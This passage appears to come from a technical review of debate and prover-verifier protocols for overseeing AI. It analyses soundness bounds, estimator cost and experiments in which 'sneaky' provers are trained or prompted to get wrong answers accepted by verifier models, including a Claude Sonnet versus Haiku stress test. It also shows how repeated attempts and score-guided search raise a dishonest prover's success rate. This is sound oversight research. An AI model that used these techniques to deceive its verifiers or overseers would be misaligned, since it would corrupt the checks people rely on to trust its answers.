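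The protocol therefore works only for arguments that are not too sensitive to such errors. A step is ρ-stable if, for every x, when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most x, the rule gives a wrong verdict on the claim with probability at most ρx, however the errors are correlated. A claim that needs all five subclaims has ρ = 5, as the example shows. If three true subclaims out of five are enough and four are true, it takes two errors to overturn the claim, so ρ = 2. If two thirds of a large set of studies support a drug, a majority rule gives ρ = 4.

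The first version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a forum post by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), likewise describes an estimator that gives each subclaim a probability conditional on the truth of the ones before it. Chen, Li and Xun, who joined the paper as authors, found that the main theorem did not follow from this definition of stability and repaired it. The July 2026 version restricts the overall probability of an error in each subclaim, as above, and lets the estimator give a joint distribution.

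With the corrected definition, an honest prover comes out ahead. Suppose ρ = 2 and the estimator's probability for the current claim is off by e. The honest prover says whether that probability is too high or too low. If the estimator is now off by at most f on each subclaim, stability ensures that the random verdict is wrong with probability at most 2f, so the estimator loses at least (e − 2f) times the stake. The prover continues with the subclaim on which the estimator is furthest off, where the error is f and the stake has doubled. The estimator can postpone the loss from round to round but can't reduce it, and in the end a person judges the claim. An initial error of e therefore gains the estimator at most e/2,048 and loses it at least e/1,024.

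An honest prover can therefore secure an expected payoff of at least 1/2,048 against any estimator, even one with unlimited computation. This requires a stable way to divide the question and a prover that knows the answer to every subclaim in that division. The soundness half of the theorem also covers dishonest provers, which may violate both conditions. For every prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to at most s/2,048 + η, where s is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a margin we can make as small as we like by allowing a larger estimator.

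### How large the estimator has to be

The theorem puts no absolute limit on the prover. It may come from any set of strategies, for example all networks of a certain design and size. The estimator is a circuit that can call a strategy from the same set at each of its gates, and its size is at most

O(q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²),

where n is the length of a claim in bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as computation "comparable" to the opponent's, and by the standards of complexity theory it is. With q and ρ fixed and d proportional to log n, the circuit is only polynomially larger than the prover.

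To be useful for training, η has to be smaller than the difference in payoff between honest and dishonest provers. A second theorem sets η = ε/ρ^(d+1) and covers equilibria in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds to it. In every such equilibrium, the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly.

With q = 5, ρ = 2, d = 10, n = 1,000, ε = 0.05 and the unstated constant in the formula set to 1, η is 0.05/2,048, or about 2.4 × 10^−5, and the circuit has about 3 × 10^19 gates. The complete tree of subclaims has 5^10 leaves, or about 10^7. This bound on the number of gates is almost three trillion times the number of questions a person would have to answer to check the entire argument.

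These inputs are modest. A thousand bits hold about 125 characters, roughly one long sentence, and ε = 0.05 guarantees only that the prover is right more than 75% of the time. Raising that to 99% requires ε = 0.002, which multiplies the circuit size by another 625. The equilibrium theorem also assumes that stability and the prover's knowledge of the subclaims each fail on at most about one question in 41,000.

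Each gate may require a run of the prover. The earlier figure for a large language model that reads and writes 10,000 tokens was 2 × 10^15 operations per run. At that rate, the circuit would need about 5 × 10^34 operations, which is a hundred million times the training compute of Grok 4. The bound for a whole debate is ten times higher, because the estimator gives new probabilities in each of the ten rounds.

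Most of this comes from a few factors:

| Factor | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ρ^(2(d+1)) | 4.2 × 10^6 | small difference in payoff after ten rounds |
| q × 2^(3q) | 1.6 × 10^5 | probabilities for all 32 combinations |
| n × d² | 10^5 | length of the claims and number of rounds |
| 1/ε² | 400 | required accuracy |

The first factor alone is almost half the number of leaves in the tree. Each additional round multiplies this factor by four and the size of the tree by five, so with the other values fixed, the formula falls below the size of the tree at d = 164, where both numbers are around 10^115.

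In general, the bound grows more slowly than the tree only if ρ² is less than q. In the drug example, ρ = 4, so the prover would have to offer at least 17 subclaims at a time, and the factor 2^(3q) would then exceed 10^15. For a vote among 99 studies, the factor would be about 10^89. The bound is therefore worst for the arguments that best illustrate stability, which are those with many independent pieces of evidence.

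### An upper bound from a proof

A real estimator may need far less compute than the formula gives. The formula is an upper bound, derived from one way of constructing an estimator that works against every possible prover.

The construction starts with equal probabilities, 1/32 for each combination of five subclaims. It then looks for a test, a small computation that may call the prover, whose average result under the estimator's probabilities differs by at least δ from its average under the true answers. If it finds one, it shifts the probabilities to reduce the difference and looks for another. After at most about 2^q/δ² corrections, no such test remains, and the prover can gain at most a small multiple of δ per round. The finished circuit repeats all these corrections for every new question. A trained network is unlikely to start from equal probabilities, and it can produce a sensible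 estimate in one run. On the other hand, the constants that do appear in the proof would make the figure about 40 times larger than setting the constant to 1 does.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can carry out the construction, since each correction requires the true answers, which only exponential computation could supply. The proof shows that the estimator exists, with the useful corrections built into its circuit as advice. Giving the honest party this advice weakens the theorem, whereas giving it to an adversary would strengthen it. The formula limits the estimator's inference compute, but it leaves open how much compute training would need to find such an estimator, or whether training would find one at all.

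The precision the estimator needs is harder to dismiss as an artefact of the proof. An honest prover can count on a reward of 1/2,048, or about 0.0005, while the final human judgement has a stake of 1. If the estimator is off by one percentage point on some type of final claim, and the prover knows in which direction, the prover can gain about 0.01, twenty times as much, by steering the debate to such a claim. An honest prover could exploit the same error, but lying brings a higher reward once false arguments lead to such claims noticeably more often than true ones.

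The small difference in payoff also affects training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that a useful signal appears after about ρ^d debates, here around 1,000, compared with 10^7 if an opponent in the older protocol picks subclaims at random. But if payoffs typically vary by 0.5 from one debate to the next, the average of a million debates still has a standard error as large as the difference in payoff.

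The guarantee also depends on the order in which the two strategies are fixed. The theorem provides an estimator for each prover, not one estimator that works against all provers, and its construction can begin only once the prover's strategy is fixed. If a developer froze the estimator and kept training the prover, the guarantee would no longer apply.

### A cheaper protocol for the same arguments

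Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a protocol that handles the same class of stable arguments without such an estimator. They noticed that ρ equals the fractional block sensitivity of the rule that combines the subclaims, a quantity already known to complexity theorists. Solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints, gives both this quantity and a good way to pick subclaims at random.

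In each round the prover divides the current claim into q subclaims and states which are true. The opponent computes the sensitivity of this step. If it exceeds ρ, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities taken from the linear program, and the debate continues with that one. A person judges the final claim.

Under the rule that three true subclaims out of five are enough, a prover that says four are true has a sensitivity of 2. The opponent picks each of the four with probability 1/4. If the claim is false, at most two subclaims can be true, so at least two of the prover's four are false, and the opponent picks a false one with probability at least 1/2. If the prover says that only three are true, the sensitivity is 3 and it loses immediately. The prover also can't use the argument from the prime number example, because a claim that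 needs every interval to be free of factors has a sensitivity of q. This applies even to an honest prover whose number is prime, which would have to find a more stable argument.

Over ten rounds, the opponent catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d = 1/1,024. A single run is therefore nearly useless, with a soundness error of up to 1,023/1,024, but the parties can repeat it. O(ρ^d log n) runs suffice, or about 10,000 in this example. The opponent then misses a false claim in every run with probability at most (1 − 1/1,024)^10,000, about one in 17,000.

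| Method (q = 5, ρ = 2, d = 10, n = 1,000) | Cost, with unstated constants set to 1 | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Check every leaf | 10^7 judgements | certain, if the judgements are right |
| Prover-estimator debate | estimator of 3 × 10^19 gates, one human judgement per debate | more than 75% of answers correct in equilibrium |
| Sensitivity-based debate | 10^4 runs, one judgement each | misses a given false claim with probability below 1/10,000 |

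If each judgement takes a minute, a person would need about 80 years of full-time work to check every leaf, but about a month for 10^4 runs. An opponent that predicts human judgements well could explore most of the paths without human help and show a person only the flawed claim it finds. Each run puts about 50 subclaims to the prover. At 2 × 10^15 operations per subclaim, the 10^4 runs need about 10^21 operations. This is 1/500,000 of the compute used to train Grok 4, a modest amount for an important question.

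The new guarantee is also qualitatively stronger, since it holds for each question instead of on average over a distribution. The opponent uses the same strategy against every prover, regardless of which subclaim is false. Soundness is statistical, so the protocol doesn't need to limit the dishonest prover's training or inference compute. The honest prover must still have the correct answers.

Li and colleagues also proved that nobody can do much better as long as human judgement is a black box. They treat the honest opponent and the judge as one checker that sees the entire tree of subclaims and may ask the oracle m questions. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the leaves correspond to different questions, then changing some of the answers can reverse the truth of the main claim while changing the checker's probability of accepting by at most m/ρ^d. To be right 99% of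 the time in both cases, the checker has to ask at least 0.98 × 1,024, or about 1,000, questions. The protocol's 10^4 exceeds this only by a factor of about log n.

When every part of an argument has to be right, ρ equals q and the lower bound is about as large as the tree, so debate saves nothing over a full check. The single-prover protocol for low-degree oracles avoids this limit, but human judgement is unlikely to meet the low-degree condition.

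### How much the judge reads

Human time may be the scarcest resource in a debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure it as the number of bits the judge must read from the question and the transcript, and give a bound without hidden constants. If a circuit of a given size can compute the answer, it is enough for the judge to read log₂(size) + 3 bits.

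The first debater again writes everything out, stating the value at every gate of the circuit. The opponent names a gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs, which takes log₂(size) bits. The judge reads the name, looks up the three values and checks them. For a circuit with a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits for the name and three for the values, or 23 in total. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge has to read at least 20 bits. Letting the judge choose at random which bits to read could save at most about three.

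Brown-Cohen and colleagues sum this up as about 20 queries for a million-bit input, however complex the problem. That seems slightly too low, because the number of queries grows with the logarithm of the circuit's size. If the circuit has as many gates as the square of the input length, which is a trillion here, the judge reads 43 bits, still very few for a circuit that large.

This requires work from the debaters, since one has to fill in a trillion values and the other has to find the wrong one. For circuits that a network could evaluate, this is no more work than doubly-efficient debate. But the paper's main theorem covers every problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and advice, and for those it assumes debaters with unlimited computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems whether so few bits are still enough when the debaters' computation is limited, and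 how the count changes when some queries are about human values. The three figures in this section measure work by different parties. The judge reads the 23 bits, the 10^4 runs involve everyone, and the 3 × 10^19 gates are the estimator's work.

### Whether a small circuit is enough

Barnes, who first described obfuscated arguments, commented on the 2025 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving before the correction. She praised the technical work but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that divide a question into parts. She also found the paper's title, which includes the phrase "avoiding obfuscation", a bit misleading.

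Jacob Pfau asked her why, and suggested two possible reasons. She might already have known that obfuscation threatens only completeness, in which case most other people should still update. Or she might have thought that finding the refutation was inefficient in practice, and that the existence of small estimator circuits was "too weak to be practically relevant".

Barnes replied that she had always considered it a problem of completeness. It is easy to be sound by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but hard to recognise honest arguments that look just like obfuscated ones. She did not think the protocol solved the examples in her original post. Irving had agreed with her first comment. Nobody in the thread answered the question about the circuits.

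The worked example suggests that Pfau's second worry was justified for that theorem, because a circuit of 3 × 10^19 gates that nobody knows how to find is little help to someone who wants to train an estimator. The sensitivity-based protocol largely removes this worry, because its opponent only has to solve a small linear program and pick at random. The protocol does not address Barnes's concern, since it rejects exactly the same unstable arguments.

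How serious that is depends on how many true claims have stable arguments. Barnes observed that the definition in the post excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope to use machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This would help with a medical review, but less with a legal contract, whose clauses no machine can check.

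One cannot simply add stability to a problem that lacks it, either. Irving noted that any problem can be spread over a finite field, much as the sum-check protocol does, which creates a lot of redundant evidence. But the prover then has to answer questions about field points, and it may not know the answers. The theorem therefore requires a prover that knows every subclaim.

Barnes saw more promise in a protocol that takes the debaters' understanding into account. In some large and unstable arguments, the debaters could quickly tell which branch contained a flaw, if there was one, because they have concepts that the judge lacks, but in the factoring example they could not. A protocol that could distinguish these two situations would accept more honest arguments without accepting obfuscated ones.

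Another commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes two similar models with access to the same heuristics, and that the estimator should also see the prover's context or reasoning. If the prover is a much stronger or very different model, he expects it to find arguments that the estimator can't handle. So limiting the prover's compute per argument is not enough if training the prover took a hundred times as much compute as training the estimator.

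Pfau thought the practical value of debate would depend on how expensive it is to train with. None of these theorems gives that figure, because they cover the gates, runs and bits for strategies that already exist, not the training a developer needs to find those strategies.

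## Verifiers trained against trained provers

Training finds only some of the possible strategies, so an honest prover may never learn the arguments that would convince a verifier, and a dishonest one may miss errors it could exploit. Those errors do no harm until an optimiser finds them, so the relevant adversary is whatever prover a training run produces within its budget. Researchers who train this adversary themselves know how long it trained and can measure how often it fools the verifier.

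### Freezing the verifier and continuing the attack

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained both the prover and the verifier as neural networks. Training rewards the verifier for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and rewards the prover when the verifier answers "yes", whatever the truth is. The two therefore cooperate when the correct answer is yes and compete when it is no.

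Anil and colleagues prove that the equilibria depend on which player commits first. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that reveal nothing. The verifier can then only guess, which is better for the prover than having every false claim rejected with certainty. If the verifier commits first and the prover responds, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols, provided that the two networks can represent at least one. This second order is the right one for a frozen verifier. The theorem on prover-estimator debate uses the opposite order, with the estimator responding to a fixed prover.

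In practice, they updated the two networks in turn to seek a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Every complete and sound protocol is a Nash equilibrium, but so are some pairs in which the verifier ignores the prover. High accuracy during training would not have shown which kind they had found, because the verifier might have learned to spot some accidental feature of dishonest messages instead of checking them. They therefore froze the verifier and attacked it in two ways. In one attack, they trained the prover for 500 more steps. In the other, they started from the prover's message and adjusted its numbers directly with a stronger optimiser for at most 300 steps, though it nearly always stopped improving before that limit.

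The experiments used two small tasks. In the first, the input is a single bit, and the prover sends one of 16 tokens to argue that the bit is 1. One token is available only if the bit is 1, so the verifier should accept only that token. In the second, each 10 × 10 pixel picture contains a red or blue plus sign, and the prover argues that the plus sign is blue. The verifier sees only parts of the picture, at positions that depend on the message, so a useful message works like a set of coordinates.

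The verifiers had a recall of 1.0 in every test, so they accepted all true claims. Their precision was 1.0 on the token task under both attacks. On the picture task, it was 1.0 against the retrained prover and 0.99 against the optimised messages. Verifiers trained with a prover that always cooperated had a recall of 1.0 but a precision of 0.0. Precision usually means the share of accepted claims that are true, which can't be zero for a verifier that accepts every true claim. Anil and colleagues also call the figure specificity, the share of false claims that the verifier rejects, which would be zero if the verifier accepted every claim. Under either definition, 0.99 corresponds to a soundness error of about 1%.

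That 1% is probably too low. The result reported for the picture task comes from the best of four training runs, at the point in training where the verifier did best against optimised messages. The verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, and a verifier selected by its score under an attack will tend to do worse when attacked again.

Anil and colleagues concede that the verifier may accept incorrect proofs that are difficult to find. They could probably have ruled this out for the picture task. The message affects the verdict only through the positions of four views, and a linear classifier adds up the evidence from them, so each view can be searched separately. Trying a 20 × 20 grid of positions for each view would take 1,600 evaluations per picture and find a message close to the worst possible one. No such search is possible when the proof is a text, because there are about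 10^1500 texts of 300 tokens.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied the game to language models at OpenAI. The prover writes a worked solution to a grade-school mathematics problem, and the verifier gives it a score. Training proceeds in rounds of two phases:

1. A verifier starts from the same initial weights as in every round. It learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
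2. The researchers freeze the verifier and train the prover against it by reinforcement learning. A prompt assigns the prover one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that score highly, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones that do.

All the problems have known answers, so a program can check whether a solution reaches the correct one. The models belong to the GPT-4 family. Kirchner and colleagues give only relative sizes. The verifiers' pretraining compute ranges from 1/10,000 of the prover's to the same amount.

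Training ran for five rounds, and the verifiers were then tested against new sneaky provers that did not share weights with a helpful one. Each verifier faced three attacks with different reward functions, and its soundness was measured by how many training steps an attack needed to find an exploit. This number generally rose over the rounds. Verifiers with 1/100 of the prover's compute withstood every attack for 8,000 steps from round 1 on. Against verifiers with 1/1,000 of the prover's compute, two of the three attacks kept finding exploits until round 4.

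Larger verifiers were harder to exploit, but a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, although they can't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause. The smallest verifiers, with 1/10,000 of the prover's compute, made training unstable and produced provers whose solutions were barely readable.

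The reward function mattered too. With one that put the assigned role ahead of persuasiveness, the sneaky prover needed fewer steps in round 3 than in round 1. Kirchner and colleagues think that the helpful and sneaky provers had drifted into different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise which prover was writing instead of finding the error. To test how separable the styles were, they trained a very small network to tell the two roles apart. Under the reward that worked best, the network was almost perfect by the end of the first round but did little better than chance in the last. Under the other reward, the roles stayed easy to separate throughout. A verifier that relies on style is likely to fail once a dishonest prover writes like the honest one.

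The step counts do not give a soundness error. For two of the attacks, an exploit counted only if 95% of the attacker's solutions were wrong and their average score matched that of the helpful prover's correct solutions. An attacker could miss this target while getting one wrong solution in ten accepted, a soundness error of 10% against that attacker. A verifier that withstood 8,000 steps may therefore still accept many wrong solutions.

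Kirchner and colleagues trained each attacker after the verifier it attacked, but they tested none larger than the prover used to train the verifier. Their results therefore don't show how a verifier would perform against the next generation of models.

### How far "all provers" exceeds the provers tested

Kirchner and colleagues also prove a theorem that resembles the one by Anil and colleagues. If the verifier commits first, an equilibrium corresponds exactly to a complete and sound protocol. The provers in this theorem are all deterministic mappings from problems to solutions.

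The important half of the proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at an equilibrium the verifier gives a positive score to some incorrect solution that the sneaky prover isn't using. The sneaky prover could then increase its reward by switching to that solution on that one problem and leaving its other answers unchanged, so the pair was not at an equilibrium.

The theorem counts no compute for the switch, but in practice the entire difficulty is finding the solution to switch to. The set of all mappings from problems to solutions includes one that gives the most convincing wrong solution to every problem, however long it would take to find. For 1,000 problems and solutions of 300 tokens, there are about 10^1,500,000 mappings, whereas the experiment ran three attacks per verifier.

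The theorem's provers are stronger than the tested ones mainly because they have done an unlimited search in advance. The limited size of a network explains little of the difference, since a terabyte of weights has room for more than a billion stored solutions of 300 tokens, enough to hold a worst-case solution for every problem in any test set. Kirchner and colleagues describe their attacks as "far from complete" and see no simple way to check a verifier against every sneaky prover, even within one model family.

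Their definition of soundness is narrower than the theorem's. It covers only provers from the same family as the helpful one, because they want to know whether one system can trust another of a certain size, architecture and training method. That is a question of concrete security, which the theorem doesn't settle. A network may be unable to change its answer to one problem without changing its answers to others, so a restricted set of provers may not be able to make the switch used in the proof.

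The proof has a similar gap on the verifier's side, because it assumes that the verifier makes no errors at equilibrium. This is harmless if the verifier can be any function, since one function accepts exactly the correct solutions. But a network with a thousandth of the prover's compute may be unable to compute that function with any setting of its weights.

Hammond and Adam-Day found a further problem with the version by Anil and colleagues, which restricts the prover to deterministic messages and the verifier to mixtures of deterministic rules. Once these restrictions are relaxed, an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system. Averaging errors over claims can cause this. Suppose one available verifier errs with probability 10% on every claim, while another is always right except on one false claim in a thousand, which it always accepts. The first is valid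 in their sense, with both error probabilities at 10%. But training that minimises the average error selects the second, and a prover that can choose its claim fools it every time.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proves an equilibrium theorem of this form for a game in which one model solves the problem and another, the translator, turns the solution into a checkable proof. The sneaky translator receives the correct answer, so it can avoid that answer without solving the problem. This makes a strong adversary easier to train, but the theorem describes the end point of training and doesn't give the number of steps needed to reach it.

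### Training a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to reach such an end point for prover-estimator debate. The models debated answers to multiple-choice questions about passages that were often several thousand words long. The prover and estimator started from the same one-billion-parameter language model, and further runs used models with three and eight billion parameters. Commercial language models replaced the human judge, checking each final claim several times and taking the majority vote.

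The main run had up to 100 iterations. Guan and Hou trained the estimator in every iteration with supervised learning, which reduced its Brier score, the squared difference between the probability it gives and the truth (1 or 0). An estimator that always answers 50% scores 0.25. They used reinforcement learning only for the prover, rewarding it for leading the debate to subclaims the estimator got wrong and for reaching correct answers. They updated the prover every fifth iteration, about 20 times in total.

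Neither network learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 60%, and its Brier score kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's, so a frozen prover would probably have done about as well. Larger models brought no clear improvement. The run with the eight-billion-parameter model needed 200 gigabytes of GPU memory and took four days for 120 iterations.

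Guan and Hou compare these results with four conditions that the theory requires:

| Condition | What they observed |
|---|---|
| The estimator's probabilities are well calibrated | Brier score varied widely, with no consistent improvement |
| The prover divides claims in a stable way | Subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support |
| Each side plays its best response | The prover barely changed, and its reward was near zero or negative |
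| The judge is reliable | Rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

The failures probably reinforced each other. If a subclaim has little to do with the original question, a correct verdict on it gives the prover almost no information about whether its answer was right.

Guan and Hou attribute the outcome to a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way gradient-based training works, and not merely to scale, but they also list small models and limited compute among the likely causes. Their run of about 20 prover updates was too short to distinguish these explanations. Kirchner and colleagues, by comparison, trained their attackers for thousands of steps. The experiment does show that a protocol with an honest equilibrium can produce nothing useful in a small training run.

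Guan and Hou's result shows much less about whether the protocol is sound, because a prover that hardly changes cannot show whether training would have made it honest or deceptive. They also did not test obfuscated arguments, and their debates were shallow and contained no planted flaws. They recommend checking the judge on claims whose answers are known for certain, and training the estimator on a fixed set of subclaims until it is calibrated, before training both sides together. This seems sensible because it would show which condition fails first.

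### Winning strategies that debaters cannot learn

More compute might not have been enough. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that a winning strategy can exist even when the debaters have no way to find it.

In this model, training is a series of rounds. In each round, the environment poses a yes-or-no question. One debater, the Proposer, predicts the answer and defends it, the other, the Responder, argues against it, and the judge gives a verdict. The correct answer always has a defence that no reply can overturn. But the debaters know only which rules the judge might be using, not which one it uses, and they never see the true answers. The model counts the wrong predictions over T rounds. The debaters can compute as much as they like between rounds, so the judge's verdicts are the scarce resource.

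In one example, the correct answer to every numbered question is no. The Proposer has two arguments for it, one that always wins and one that lets the Responder get the verdict "yes". Which argument wins varies from question to question without a pattern. A Proposer with a list of the winning arguments would win every round, but one without the list can only guess. It loses half the rounds to a good Responder however long it trains, because every question is new.

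The example also has one special question, on which the judge always announces the correct answer, whatever the debaters argue. Lechner and colleagues evaluate opposed debaters by their regret, which is roughly the number of losses they could have avoided if they had known the judge's rule. On the numbered questions, no Proposer can guarantee a regret below T/2. A Proposer that answers the special question by tossing a coin every time has a regret no worse than T/2, so it counts as optimal. If the environment then poses only the special question, this Proposer keeps being wrong half the time and never improves. Two cooperating debaters, who share the goal of making few wrong predictions, make at most one mistake, because they always answer no to numbered questions and learn the answer to the special question from the judge's first verdict on it.

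Lechner and colleagues prove that one optimal pair of opposed debaters fails to learn in this case, which is weaker than their claim that learning is impossible for opposed debaters here. A Proposer that remembered the first verdict on the special question would be just as optimal by their criterion and would make at most one wrong prediction. The example therefore shows that playing optimally against an opponent doesn't guarantee learning, but not that opposition prevents it. Cooperation is also a large assumption for provers that may be dishonest.

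A stronger result concerns judges who make errors. Suppose there is one question and 400 possible arguments. Either the answer is no and the judge always says no, or the answer is yes and the judge says yes only when a debater uses one hidden argument. The debaters can try two arguments per round, so they can test all 400 in 200 rounds. If they alternate between predicting yes and no during those rounds, they make exactly 100 mistakes and none afterwards.

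If the judge gives a wrong "no" the first ten times the hidden argument comes up, the debaters have to try every argument more than ten times before they can rule it out. By Lechner and colleagues' calculation, any strategy then makes an average of about 1,000 mistakes in the first 4,000 rounds. Wrong verdicts in at most 0.25% of the rounds thus cause wrong predictions in about a quarter of them.

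In general, if the best strategy makes d mistakes with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can raise that number to at least a constant times dk. Cooperating debaters can always keep it to 16dk on average, so the bound is correct up to a constant factor. Wrong labels add far fewer mistakes for learners who otherwise see the true answers. With k wrong labels, their mistakes grow like k + √(kd) + d, which is about 140 for d = 100 and k = 10 if the constants are 1.

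The bound is for the worst case, in which errors occur exactly when they do the most damage. If the judge erred at random in 0.25% of rounds, the hidden argument would almost always be revealed on the first try. The main concern is systematic error, such as a judge always dismissing the decisive argument because it sounds implausible.

The same reasoning limits dishonest provers. If a verifier has one exploitable argument among 2^40, and an attacker sees only verdicts and has no information about which argument it is, the attacker needs about 2^39 attempts on average. More training compute doesn't reduce that number. The protection disappears if the attacker has a copy of the verifier. It also disappears if nearly successful arguments receive higher scores, as they did in the experiments by Kirchner and colleagues, because the attacker can use those scores to improve its arguments.

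### Two readings of a weak adversary

When a trained adversary fails to fool a verifier, one can take the failure at face value. If a developer trains one prover against a verifier and then freezes both, the verifier will face only that prover. Other mappings from problems to solutions might fool the verifier every time, but they don't matter if nobody searches for them. People relied on SHA-1 for years on similar grounds.

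The experiments also contain some evidence for the opposite reading, that a longer or better search would have succeeded. In the picture task, the retrained prover found no errors in the frozen verifier, but optimising the messages directly revealed some. Similarly, a tester who had tried only one of Kirchner and colleagues' three attacks might have concluded several rounds too early that the verifiers with 1/1,000 of the prover's compute were sound.

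An adversary can succeed without any training against the verifier. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a test on 198 difficult science questions in which the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told to defend a wrong answer before a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which acted as the verifier. The verifier accepted the wrong answer 12 times (6.1%). When the prover was also told to keep up a convincing defence against a smaller model, the verifier accepted 18 (9.1%), a difference that could be due to chance. The paper states that these rates cover two particular strategies and do not estimate the error against every prover that adapts. An attacker could start with the same instructions and then train to improve on these rates.

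| Experiment | Training against the verifier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues, picture task | 500 steps for the prover, or up to 300 on the messages | no false claims accepted, or about 1% |
| Kirchner and colleagues, verifier with 1/1,000 of prover's compute | up to 8,000 steps | exploits until round 4 |
| Kirchner and colleagues, verifier with 1/100 of prover's compute | up to 8,000 steps | no exploit after round 0 |
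| Guan and Hou | about 20 updates | no clear learning |
| *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* | none | 6.1% and 9.1% of wrong answers accepted |

Taking a failed attack at face value seems justified only while the developer controls all training against the verifier. That condition may hold inside one company, where the main worry is that a prover learns to deceive as a side effect of its own training. It no longer holds once the developer continues training the prover, replaces it with a stronger model, or gives outsiders access to the verifier. The attackers' budgets are then unknown, and their methods may improve, as attacks on SHA-1 did.

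Even when the budget is known, a failed attack is informative only if the same attack works on a verifier known to be weak. Anil and colleagues had such a comparison because their verifiers trained with a cooperative prover accepted every false claim. Kirchner and colleagues had the verifiers from their early rounds. Guan and Hou had no weak verifier for comparison, so their prover's failure is not evidence that the estimator was hard to exploit.

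### Which figures a paper has to publish

The number of training steps is not enough to estimate compute, because the compute per step can differ enormously. Suppose that Kirchner and colleagues' attackers generated 1,000 solutions of 300 tokens in each of 8,000 steps, or 2.4 billion tokens in total. At 2 operations per active parameter to generate a token and about 6 more to train on it, an attacker with 100 billion active parameters would have used about 2 × 10^21 operations, and one with a trillion would have used ten times as many. The paper gives no absolute model sizes, so readers cannot tell which figure is closer. Even the larger figure is only 1/25,000 of the compute used to train Grok 4.

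To judge whether a verifier would withstand a particular adversary, a reader needs at least the following:

- the size and pretraining compute of both networks, in absolute terms
- the operations used to train each attacker, including failed runs and the search for good settings
- the number of arguments the attacker submitted to the verifier, and whether it received weights, scores or only verdicts
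- the share of false claims accepted, at a threshold fixed in advance, with the number of claims tested
- how the researchers chose the verifier, and whether they attacked it afresh after choosing it

The share of false claims accepted is most useful when a paper gives it for several training budgets. Suppose an attacker gets 0.1% of false claims accepted after 10^19 training operations, 0.3% after 10^20 and 1% after 10^21. If the trend continued, the figure would be about 10% after 10^23. Readers couldn't see this trend if the paper reported only the 1%. The extrapolation could still be too low, because a new attack method can raise the acceptance rate at every budget.

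Kirchner and colleagues came closest to measuring such a curve when they counted the steps to an exploit, but they varied the size of the verifier, not the attacker. Of the two experiments from 2026, Guan and Hou's varied the size of the models, but the prover learned too little at any size to show a trend, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* did not train its provers.

Measuring the curve would take little more compute than the attack that researchers already plan to run. If the largest run takes 10^21 operations, runs with 10^20, 10^19 and 10^18 operations against the same frozen verifier would add about 11% to that.

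## Search and repeated sampling against a fixed verifier

A prover with frozen weights can still improve its chances against a verifier by using more inference compute and more attempts. It can argue for the same false claim several times, write many drafts and submit the best one, or revise one draft step by step using the verifier's score.

### What another attempt is worth

If each attempt fools the verifier with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability

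1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each independent attempt passes the verifier with probability p, then at least one of k attempts passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. When kp is well below 1, this is close to kp, so ten attempts are about ten times as likely to succeed as one. For small p, the probability reaches 95% after about 3/p attempts.

In the stress test in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended, which gives an estimate of p. If every attempt had this chance, at least one of 20 independent attempts would succeed with probability 1 − (186/198)^20, or about 71%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for p is wide, from about 3.5% to 10.3%, which corresponds to a probability of 51% to 89% for 20 attempts.

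The rate also depends on the claims. In other runs, Sonnet tried to answer the same questions correctly, and Haiku accepted 7 of Sonnet's 47 wrong first answers (15%) unchanged. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has harder questions, Haiku accepted 134 of 417 (32%). At that rate, at least one of six independent attempts would succeed about 90% of the time. Honest mistakes got past the verifier more often than deliberate ones, probably because Haiku often can't check answers to the questions that Sonnet gets wrong.

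A defender can cap the number of attempts. At p = 6.1%, a dishonest prover collects 15.5 rejections on average before its first success, so anyone who counts rejections has a good chance of noticing. But a cap also affects honest provers, because Haiku accepted only 101 of Sonnet's 151 correct first answers (67%) unchanged. If attempts are independent, a cap has these effects:

| Attempts allowed | False claim accepted | True claim accepted |
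|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 67% |
| 3 | 17% | 96% |
| 10 | 46% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 71% | over 99.9% |

Three attempts recover most of the true claims, and further attempts help almost only the dishonest prover.

### Why attempts on one question are not independent

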